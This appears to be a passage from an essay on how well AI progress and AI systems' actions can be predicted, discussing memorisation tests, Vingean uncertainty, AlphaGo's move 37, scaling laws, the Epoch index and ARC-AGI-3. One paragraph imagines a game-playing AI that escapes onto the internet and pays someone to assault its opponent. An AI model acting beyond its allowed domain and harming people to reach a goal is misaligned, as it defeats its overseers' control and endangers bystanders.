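Another way to stop a model from remembering the answer is to disguise the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test of this kind on an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. In each trial, the model had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterprets an existing theory, meaning that it makes the same predictions with less structure. For example, Einstein kept Lorentz's equations but dropped the ether. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The test used three historical episodes and two invented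 ones.

| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The article concludes that, on these episodes, the model behaved as if it were recalling answers rather than judging them. The relativity result fits this conclusion, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) makes the theory recognizable even when the symbols are renamed. Excluding relativity, the model got only 35 per cent right with the names hidden.

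Memory explains the results on the invented episodes less well. The model couldn't have remembered these episodes from history books, yet its score on them fell from 83 to 25 per cent when the names were removed. Meaningful names may help a model reason as well as remember, just as a physicist would find a paper harder to follow if every quantity in it had an arbitrary label. The 60 trials in each condition were 12 repeats of the same five episodes, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 different episodes would be. The article doesn't claim that the result holds more widely.

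### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that Hassabis's test is beyond current language models whatever they have read. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, borrows a diagram from one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist jumps from sense experience to axioms and then deduces their consequences. The argument is roughly:

1. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement, so there was no pattern in the data that pointed to a new theory.
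2. Nobody can deduce new axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
3. So Einstein needed a jump, which he made by imagining what a falling person would experience.
4. Language models can find patterns and make deductions, but they have no physical experience to jump from.
5. So a language model with Einstein's knowledge could not have invented general relativity.

Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might even have avoided a mistake that took Einstein two years to correct. In 1913, Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations disagreed with Newton's for weak gravity. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that language models can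 choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can invent an explanation when nobody has yet supplied the words for it.

Einstein had little new data, as step 1 says, but he had another kind of clue, the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find contradictions like this in the literature. Physicists also knew, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, though nobody could explain why. A model trained on text could have read about both. We would need a test to find out whether it could have put them together, and Zahavy bases step 4 on how language models learn rather than on a test.

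Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems a world model, a simulator in which they could run thought experiments. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model calls such a simulator at a few points in its reasoning. But an accurate simulator built in 1907 would have followed Newton's laws, which already imply that dropped objects behave the same way in an accelerating lift as they do on Earth. Einstein went further by supposing that the same holds for everything else, including light, and he couldn't have learned that from the simulator.

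Physicists have also invented concepts without imagining any experience. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the example of the charm quark, which theorists proposed so that certain unobserved processes would cancel out in their equations. Experimenters found it years later. Zahavy allows that in mathematics the jump might start from abstract structures instead of physical sensation. If that is also true of parts of physics, a system that works only with symbols might be able to make the jump.

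*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) reverses Zahavy's argument. If AI scientists keep producing new results, that would suggest that scientific reasoning doesn't need an explicit world model. The claim is conditional, and the evidence so far favors Zahavy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* surveys fourteen automated discovery systems and finds none designed to take a theory that already fits the data and return one that fits equally well with less structure. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) finds no strong grounds yet for confidence that current systems would pass a version of the Einstein test with a 1905 cutoff.

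### Asking the right question

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay, but for a different reason. He compared language models to excellent students, who answer the questions they are given. He thinks breakthroughs come from people who ask a question nobody else has thought of and suspect the textbooks are wrong. Unlike Zahavy's objection, Wolf's doesn't depend on physical experience, and developers might overcome it by training models differently.

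Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, take a position between the two. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and find that AI has produced the first two but never the third. They still see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, and cite as evidence an OpenAI model's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found by Anthropic's Fable. Both results are impressive, but people had posed the problems, so neither result rebuts Wolf's argument.

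Shalyt and colleagues think the main difficulty is deciding which new ideas are worth pursuing. Suppose a model writes 1,000 theories of gravity and one of them is Einstein's. An examiner who uses a textbook to pick it out supplies about 10 bits of information that nobody had in 1911. Good physicists have a sense of which ideas are worth the effort, but Shalyt and colleagues point out that they rarely write down how they choose, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models toward a field's consensus, whereas Einstein worked for years on an idea that others thought hopeless.

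The fact that AI has not yet produced a new framework is only weak evidence that it can't, because people rarely produce one either. If physicists found one every twenty years on average, and AI systems had been as good at it for the past five years, the Poisson formula would still give a 78 per cent chance that AI had produced none.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest using artificial worlds with hidden laws, as well as historical tests, to evaluate AI systems. The British research agency ARIA has built a benchmark of this kind. In its *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), an AI scientist called Albert can act and take measurements in a virtual world for up to 24 hours before its best theory is submitted. Nobody has written about the hidden laws, so researchers can test the strongest current models without worrying that they learned the answers in training. But the designers of such a world must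 be able to state its laws, so success would not show that a model can find concepts those designers lack.

If AI systems passed both kinds of test and still found no comparable theory in the real world, Shalyt and colleagues think the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or impossible to test. Another explanation, based on Wolf's objection, is that the systems may be unable to choose a solvable problem themselves, since in both kinds of test someone has already chosen one that has an answer.

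## Predicting what a more capable mind achieves without predicting how

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that we can often predict what a more capable mind will achieve without predicting how. He used the example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion from 1985 to 2000. Almost everyone can predict that Kasparov would beat them, but hardly anyone can predict each of his moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as he did by making the same moves.

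Yudkowsky, who played about two games of chess a year, could guess a little about Kasparov's moves, for instance that he wouldn't allow checkmate on the next turn. But he would have made the same guesses about an ordinary grandmaster, because in either case he could only look for the best move he could see. So his belief that Kasparov was stronger affected who he thought would win, but not which moves he expected.

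### A 400-point advantage

Chess ratings make the same kind of prediction with numbers. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual system, in which a player rated R₁ has an expected score against a player rated R₂ of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If Kasparov's rating is 2,800 and Mr G's is 2,400, the exponent is −1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A 200-point rating advantage gives 0.76, and an 800-point advantage gives 0.99.

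Over 100 games, then, we should expect Kasparov to score about 91 points. He might win 91 games and lose nine, or win 82 and draw 18, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. It contains nothing about moves, because ratings depend only on results. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one. Kasparov and Mr G needn't have played each other before, as long as they have played some of the same people.

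### A player built from guesses

Someone who can't predict an opponent's next move may still know enough to predict who will win. To show this, Yudkowsky imagined a second opponent, a computer. In every position, Yudkowsky gives each legal move a probability that Kasparov would choose it, and the computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. He is exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as he would be about Kasparov's, but he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose to Kasparov.

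Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI and mathematics, repeats the story with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. If Deep Blue makes a move we thought improbable, we should expect the rest of the game to go worse for us, because the machine has probably found something we missed, but if the randomised player makes one, we should expect to win sooner.

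An invented example shows how this can happen even though the probabilities are the same. Suppose that in 1,000 positions Yudkowsky thinks a queen sacrifice looks terrible and gives it a 1 per cent chance. If he is calibrated, Kasparov sacrifices his queen in about ten of these positions, and they are the ten in which it works. The randomised player also does it about ten times, but in positions picked at random, so each sacrifice has only a 1 per cent chance of working. Both opponents surprise him equally often, but Kasparov's surprises are good moves and nearly all of the randomised player's are blunders.

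The randomised player is weak because the person guessing the moves is weak. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out which ten positions were the right ones. Her guesses would then be almost certain, and a player that drew its moves from them would play like Kasparov. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article made a similar point by asking what would happen if Kasparov supplied the probabilities himself. The commenter expected an extremely strong player, and one exactly as good as Kasparov if he had solved chess completely.

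Other readers objected to the way Yudkowsky used the word "calibrated". He had said that even a novice could be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37. One reader imagined a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. A forecaster who gives heads and tails a probability of 50 per cent each counts as calibrated, because exactly half of the outcomes she gives that probability occur. If she changes her forecast to 49.9 per cent for heads and 50.1 per cent for tails, she becomes badly calibrated, because the outcome she gives 49.9 per cent occurs 99 per cent of the time.

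As with the forecasts of open conjectures, average surprisal is a better guide to a forecast's quality than calibration alone. Both of these forecasts average about 1 bit of surprisal per toss, compared with 0.08 bits for a forecast that gives heads its true probability. But Yudkowsky had already conceded that the novice's forecast was useless, and his argument requires only a forecaster who is calibrated and does better than the novice.

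Another reader pointed out a contradiction. Yudkowsky had written that the computer would sometimes open by pushing the pawn in front of its king's knight two squares, which the real Kasparov would never do. If Yudkowsky was certain of that, he should have given the move a probability of zero, and the computer would never play it. He must have meant "hardly ever". The correction doesn't undermine the argument, because in the example of the queen sacrifices the computer makes only types of moves that Kasparov also makes.

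A third objection is to Yudkowsky's claim that it is remarkable to know a result without knowing the steps. Such predictions turn out to be ordinary. We can't predict the moves of an opponent who picks legal moves blindly, but we can be sure of beating him, and surer with each absurd move. Another reader gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the temperature but not when the heating will turn on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Kasparov's actions, like the thermostat's but unlike the blind opponent's, depend on whether they lead to the result. If something blocks one way of getting there, he looks for another.

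### A story nobody could write

Yudkowsky credits the idea to Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Vinge law*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reprints Vinge's account of trying to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky turned this into a rule that authors can't write realistic characters much cleverer than themselves, because they would have to be that clever to know how the characters think.

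Authors can partly get round the rule. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But this only makes the character faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished a faster mind from a better one, and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would produce any human insight.

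Vinge was much more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about what we can foresee. He wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because once machines surpassed human intelligence we would have to discard our models of the world. Yet in the same essay he predicted when this would happen, saying he would be surprised if such machines arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky thinks we can also predict some of the consequences, provided we know what the machines are trying to do.

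### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, it turned away from a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone just beneath a single white one elsewhere. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a *Wired* report that the commentators could not begin to judge the move. An article on the "legendary" move 37 in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) reports that people at first took it for a mistake. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) notes that Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. He lost the game, and said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

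AlphaGo learned first from thousands of games between human experts, and then from playing against versions of itself. From the human games it could estimate how likely a person was to play any move, and for move 37 it put the chance at 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of about 13.3 bits. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* misleadingly describes this as the chance of the move "being used", but as Google explained at the time, it was the chance of a human playing it. Someone with a copy of the program could have given a very different probability of AlphaGo playing it.

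Move 37 stood out because it was both improbable and good. Low probability alone would not have made it remarkable. There were about 325 empty points on the board, and most of them would have been poor places to play. If a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing each of 200 of those points, they would play one of the 200 about once in every fifty such positions, and nearly all of those moves would be forgettable errors.

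A surprising move also doesn't show which player is stronger. By AlphaGo's estimate, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Hassabis (2016) reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the commentator Michael Redmond thought the move won Lee the game, which was his only win of the match.

Observers could therefore reasonably suspect a mistake in the second game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superb player makes a move this strange in one position in 1,000 and a flawed program in one in 100. After the move, an observer who had thought AlphaGo equally likely to be superb or flawed should have lowered the chance that it was superb from 50 to 9 per cent, while one who had been 99 per cent sure that it was superb should still have been 91 per cent sure. Arbital's advice to expect the worst from a surprising move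 works only for someone who already has good evidence that the opponent is better.

Hardly anyone had such evidence in March 2016. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October, but Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that professionals were not alarmed, because AlphaGo's play looked familiar and it made mistakes. Lee Sedol predicted he would win in a landslide, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. He lost 4–1, and Google wrote that the result surprised everyone, including its own team.

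The Elo formula shows how little forecasters could learn from the Fan Hui result. It gives a player's expected score, which in Go is roughly the chance of winning because draws are very rare. A player with a 200-point advantage wins five games in a row 25 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a 400-point advantage and 95 per cent for 800 points. A 5–0 score makes a small advantage unlikely but barely distinguishes a large one from an enormous one. To predict the match with Lee, a forecaster needed to make that distinction and guess how much AlphaGo had improved in five months.

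A well-informed forecaster could have predicted that some of AlphaGo's moves would look strange to experts. In the 1990s a backgammon program that also learned by playing against itself had led experts to change some of their opening moves. But that forecast would not have identified move 37.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to turn the argument from chess into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its goals. His proof is short:

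1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This argument resembles MacIntyre's. He argued that predicting the invention of the wheel requires already having the idea of it, and this argument claims that predicting a genius requires already having a genius's ability. Step 3 is the weakest, because people can match a cleverer mind's decisions without being as clever.

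In a simple enough game, a person can predict a more capable mind's exact moves by working out perfect play. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the piles have one, two and four counters, the only winning first move is to take one counter from the pile of four. Anyone who knows the theory of Nim can predict that a superintelligence that wants to win will do this. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids such cases by covering only domains too complicated for perfect play. Even in chess, which is too complicated for perfect play, someone who has read Kasparov's old games can predict many of his opening moves from memory.

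Running a copy is a more general way to get around step 3. If the superintelligence is a program, a person with the code and a faster computer can find out what it will do before it does it. A reader of *Vinge's Principle* suggested that she could even work through the code with pencil and paper, though any interesting program would take her far longer than a lifetime. She would be making the same decisions as the program without understanding any of them, just as the operator who simulated Einstein might know no physics.

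Yampolskiy could reply that the woman and her computer together are as smart as the superintelligence, since the computer contains one. But then his theorem applies only to people without such a computer. *Vinge's Principle* likewise limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid".

A copy doesn't always give the same answer as the original. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that training involved chance. A second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have tried moves like move 37 when playing itself, and so might not have learned how good they were. The predictor therefore needs the trained program itself, and even that may give her only probabilities if it also uses chance while playing.

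Someone who can't predict a good move may still recognise it. Fan Hui told *Wired* that he had never seen a human play move 37, and according to The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016), he thought it odd before he saw its beauty. Players who would not have found the move can now use it. Ten years after move 37, the Korean champion Shin Jinseo played a similar move in an exhibition game against Hassabis, according to Kim's (2026) report on the AlphaGo anniversary for the Korean news agency Newspim.

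Fan Hui came to see the move's beauty once it was on the board, but by then he knew that AlphaGo had chosen it. That choice gave him all of the about 8.3 bits of information needed to single out one of the 325 empty points. To find the move himself by considering each point in turn, he would have had to give every odd-looking point the attention he gave this one.

People can also fail to recognize that a solution would work when they are shown it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century. They would understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but not the air conditioner, because they would lack the facts that explain why it works. They would be convinced only when somebody built one and switched it on.

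Yampolskiy's theorem is convincing only as a claim about unaided people in complicated domains, and he accepts that even they can predict better than chance. He also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, which doesn't follow. The programmers of a chess computer can't predict its moves, but they can write it so that it provably never makes an illegal one. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a single method that can check every program for a given kind of behaviour, but engineers only need to check the program they choose to build.

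### When outcomes stop being predictable

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a strange city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. He only has to know where his friend wants to go, and believe that his friend knows the roads and plans and drives well enough to get there.

Suppose the city has two airports, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the friend is heading for the wrong one. If he drives badly, they may not reach either. Better driving raises their chance of reaching the right airport towards 70 per cent, but never above it. Greater capability makes an agent's results more predictable only to someone who knows its goal. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", if they know it at all. Two forecasters could agree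 that a system will achieve that goal and still expect very different worlds.

We can predict a little without knowing the goal. Arbital's example is an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects a superintelligence to spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light. Both predictions are about means that would serve many different goals, so we can't infer the goal from them. To predict a superintelligence's goal, Bostrom says, we would have to work out which values its creators are likely to have.

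The domain determines what can happen. Go has fixed rules and, as Dean notes, a single reward at the end, for winning, so everybody knows the possible outcomes before play begins. Most of the world isn't like this, and even in a game, a player may be able to act outside the rules. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a competent human, but Yudkowsky imagines one that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. In an open domain, a forecaster may be right that an agent will reach its goal but badly wrong about everything else that happens on the way. Well-tested science still excludes some outcomes, such as a chemist turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, however clever she is.

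Breakthroughs are harder to predict than chess results because an unsolved problem has no rating, whereas Kasparov's expected score depends on his opponent's rating as well as his own. We usually learn how hard a problem was only when somebody solves it, and it may have no solution. The planet Vulcan doesn't exist, but Le Verrier would have been a strong favourite to find it after he correctly predicted Neptune's position.

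## Forecasting AI capabilities from measured trends

Researchers can't rate an unsolved problem, but they can rate an AI system by giving it problems that people have already solved and counting how many it gets right. These scores have risen fairly steadily for years. The steadiness is puzzling because the rise depends on inventions, and it is hard to predict when inventions will come.

Part of the explanation is that many small ideas add up to steadier progress than a few big ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that AI improves through 100 small ideas a year on average, each worth the same and arriving independently. By the Poisson formula, a year's progress will usually be within about 10 per cent of the average. If AI instead improves through one big idea a year on average, about 37 per cent of years will bring no progress. In the first case, a forecaster can predict the total without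 knowing what any of the ideas will be.

Recent progress has looked more like the first case. The Decoder reports that the lead on one index of general AI capability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The steps have become smaller and more frequent. Developers have also kept spending more on computing power, which improves their models in a surprisingly regular way.

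### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is its average surprisal per token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of C, the amount of computation used in training:

L = a × C^(−b).

They estimated b at about 0.05, so ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a constant to the formula. It represents the surprisal that no model can remove, because the earlier words of a text don't fully determine the next one.

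These scaling laws can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But a scaling law only predicts what developers will get from scaling up the same method, and a better method can beat that prediction. Hoffmann's team trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text and got better results from the same amount of computation, an improvement nobody could have predicted from Kaplan's curve.

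### Why success at a task can jump

Most people care more about whether a model can write a working program or finish a proof than about its loss. Success at such tasks can rise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the model has to get every one right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy per step is p, its chance of success is p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 50 correct steps | Surprisal of success |
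|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7.6 bits |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 3.7 bits |
| 0.98 | 36.4% | 1.5 bits |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 0.7 bits |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 0.1 bits |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the model from almost certain failure to success about 60 per cent of the time. A model that can correct its own mistakes will do better, but its success rate can still jump.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then scored far better. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that accuracy and exact-match scores jump because nearly right answers get no credit, while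 the probability a model assigns to each correct token improves smoothly.

Both sides can be right about the 50-step task. The accuracy per step improves gradually, but someone who needs a finished proof gets one from the later model and almost never from the earlier one. Schaeffer's point helps a forecaster who can measure the accuracy per step and knows how many steps the task has. If she thinks it has 50 steps and it has 100, a model with an accuracy of 0.99 per step will succeed 37 per cent of the time instead of the 60 per cent she would expect.

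### Predicting scores on particular tasks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved linearly with a suitably transformed loss on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as models improved, or jumped.

The same task could also give different results in two studies. On common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices. On yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar. Some of the 61 per cent may therefore reflect how researchers ran the tests. Lourie and colleagues compare the problem to the early difficulties of training neural networks, which researchers overcame.

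Forecasters can also predict scores without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned how scores tend to develop by training on the past scores of many published models. On 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Like predicting a physicist's citations from the careers of other physicists, this method works as long as the new case resembles the old ones.

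When every small model scores close to zero, there is no trend to extend. A method published in November 2026 by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gets round this by giving the models part of the answer. The researchers show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and vary how much they reveal. Weak models now get some problems right. In the simplest version of their law, accuracy is

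σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Elo's formula, C is the logarithm of the computation used in training and H is the size of the hint. More help has much the same effect as a bigger model. The researchers fit the curve to small models with hints, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without any.

They tested this on school mathematics problems, using a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of computation. The largest got 25.9 per cent of the problems right. The best version of the method, which also used a stronger model to supply the hints, predicted this score to within 3 points using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Forecasts based on scores near zero can be too low or too high. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and one fitted to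 only the three smallest gave a prediction that was too high.

Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the predictions were about existing models whose results could be looked up, and some families had only five or six models. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, because the hints come from that solution. In 1990, nobody could have used it to estimate how close a machine was to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, because Wiles had not yet proved it.

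### The Epoch index and reasoning models

Averaging over many tasks gives a smoother trend, since jumps on some tasks offset flat stretches on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. It works much like a chess rating, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

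Epoch AI looked at 17 models that had each set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. Two lines joined by a bend fitted their scores better than one straight line. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. According to Epoch's figures, the evidence favours the bend by a factor of 5.7, so someone who had thought both accounts equally likely should now give the bend a probability of 85 per cent. Extending the old line from April 2024 would have produced a forecast about 12 points too low for the end of 2025, roughly the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

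Reasoning models seem to have arrived too late to explain the bend, though they are the obvious explanation. Developers train these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and reward them when the answer is right. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August, before anyone outside OpenAI could use either model.

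The dates can be reconciled, because Epoch's method forced the lines before and after the change to meet. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using data from 1 September 2026. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, so the new models brought a jump as well as a faster rise. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. A method that allows a bend but no jump would therefore date the change too early even if reasoning models had caused all of it.

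Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the explanation on four measures. The researchers repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The fourth measure, built from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

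This is good evidence that something changed when reasoning models arrived, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the idea of training models to reason. At about the same time, developers began using much more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in general. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

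Reasoning models are thus a likely case of a new idea changing a trend. Some people could have thought of the idea in advance, since researchers had been prompting models to work step by step since 2022 and AlphaGo had been trained with reinforcement learning years earlier. But nobody could have used the index to predict when the two would be combined. OpenAI's own researchers had inside knowledge, as Katz had of Wiles's proof, but most other forecasters did not.

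After its slope changed, the trend was useful for forecasting again. The new rate of 15.5 points a year was estimated from data up to December 2025. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, it implies a record of about 163 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. The old rate would have implied 157.

The trend may be changing again. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Globaia reports that this length rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, about fifteen doublings, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Globaia also reports that METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

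### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

A smooth index can hide very uneven progress on a single test. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent when the foundation launched the test in March 2026.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
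|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | – | 62.7% |

Epoch's figures are from 1 September, before Astra's release. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out two weeks apart and had almost the same score on the index, yet one scored nearly four times as high as the other on ARC-AGI-3. No one could have predicted that gap from their index scores alone.

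Extrapolating from the early ARC-AGI-3 scores would also have worked badly. By the end of May, the odds of success had tripled in the two months since the launch, a rate that implied a score of about 8 per cent by 3 September. By mid-July, the steeper rise from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol implied about 45 per cent by the same date. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the previous test, had warned against reading much into such low scores because, in its designers' experience, those below 5 per cent were mostly noise.

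The history of that test was a better guide. In May 2025 the best models scored about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent. A forecaster who expected ARC-AGI-3 to follow the same pattern would have predicted a rapid rise at some point, though probably not within six months. In July the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, if the line on the chart were extended, ARC-AGI-3 would be "saturated by the end of the year".

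Whether that forecast came true early depends on how the test is run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly to the loss of its earlier reasoning. The standard scores are fair for comparing models, but they may understate what a customer could get a model to do.

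The scoring also makes the rise look more sudden than it was. The Decoder explains that the test squares a model's efficiency, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets 1 per cent for that level, one that needs twice as many gets 25 per cent, and one that needs the same number gets full marks. As with the 50-step task, steady improvement barely raises the score at first and then raises it sharply.

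Squaring can't explain all of the improvement, since models also began to solve games that no earlier model had solved. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's gains to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises another possibility, that Anthropic trained the model on similar puzzles after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, and it did worse than that model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Publishing a benchmark may therefore speed up progress on it.

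The designers themselves wrongly forecast that even an AI system that solved the games would need far more moves than a person. With its own software, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change", but doesn't claim that it has human-level general intelligence.

### Forecasters' records

Professional and tournament forecasters have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome with a surprisal of 5.4 bits for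 the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

A single unexpected advance in training could have caused all four errors, so they are weaker evidence of bias than four unrelated mistakes would be. The participants also expected the cost of green hydrogen to fall faster than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

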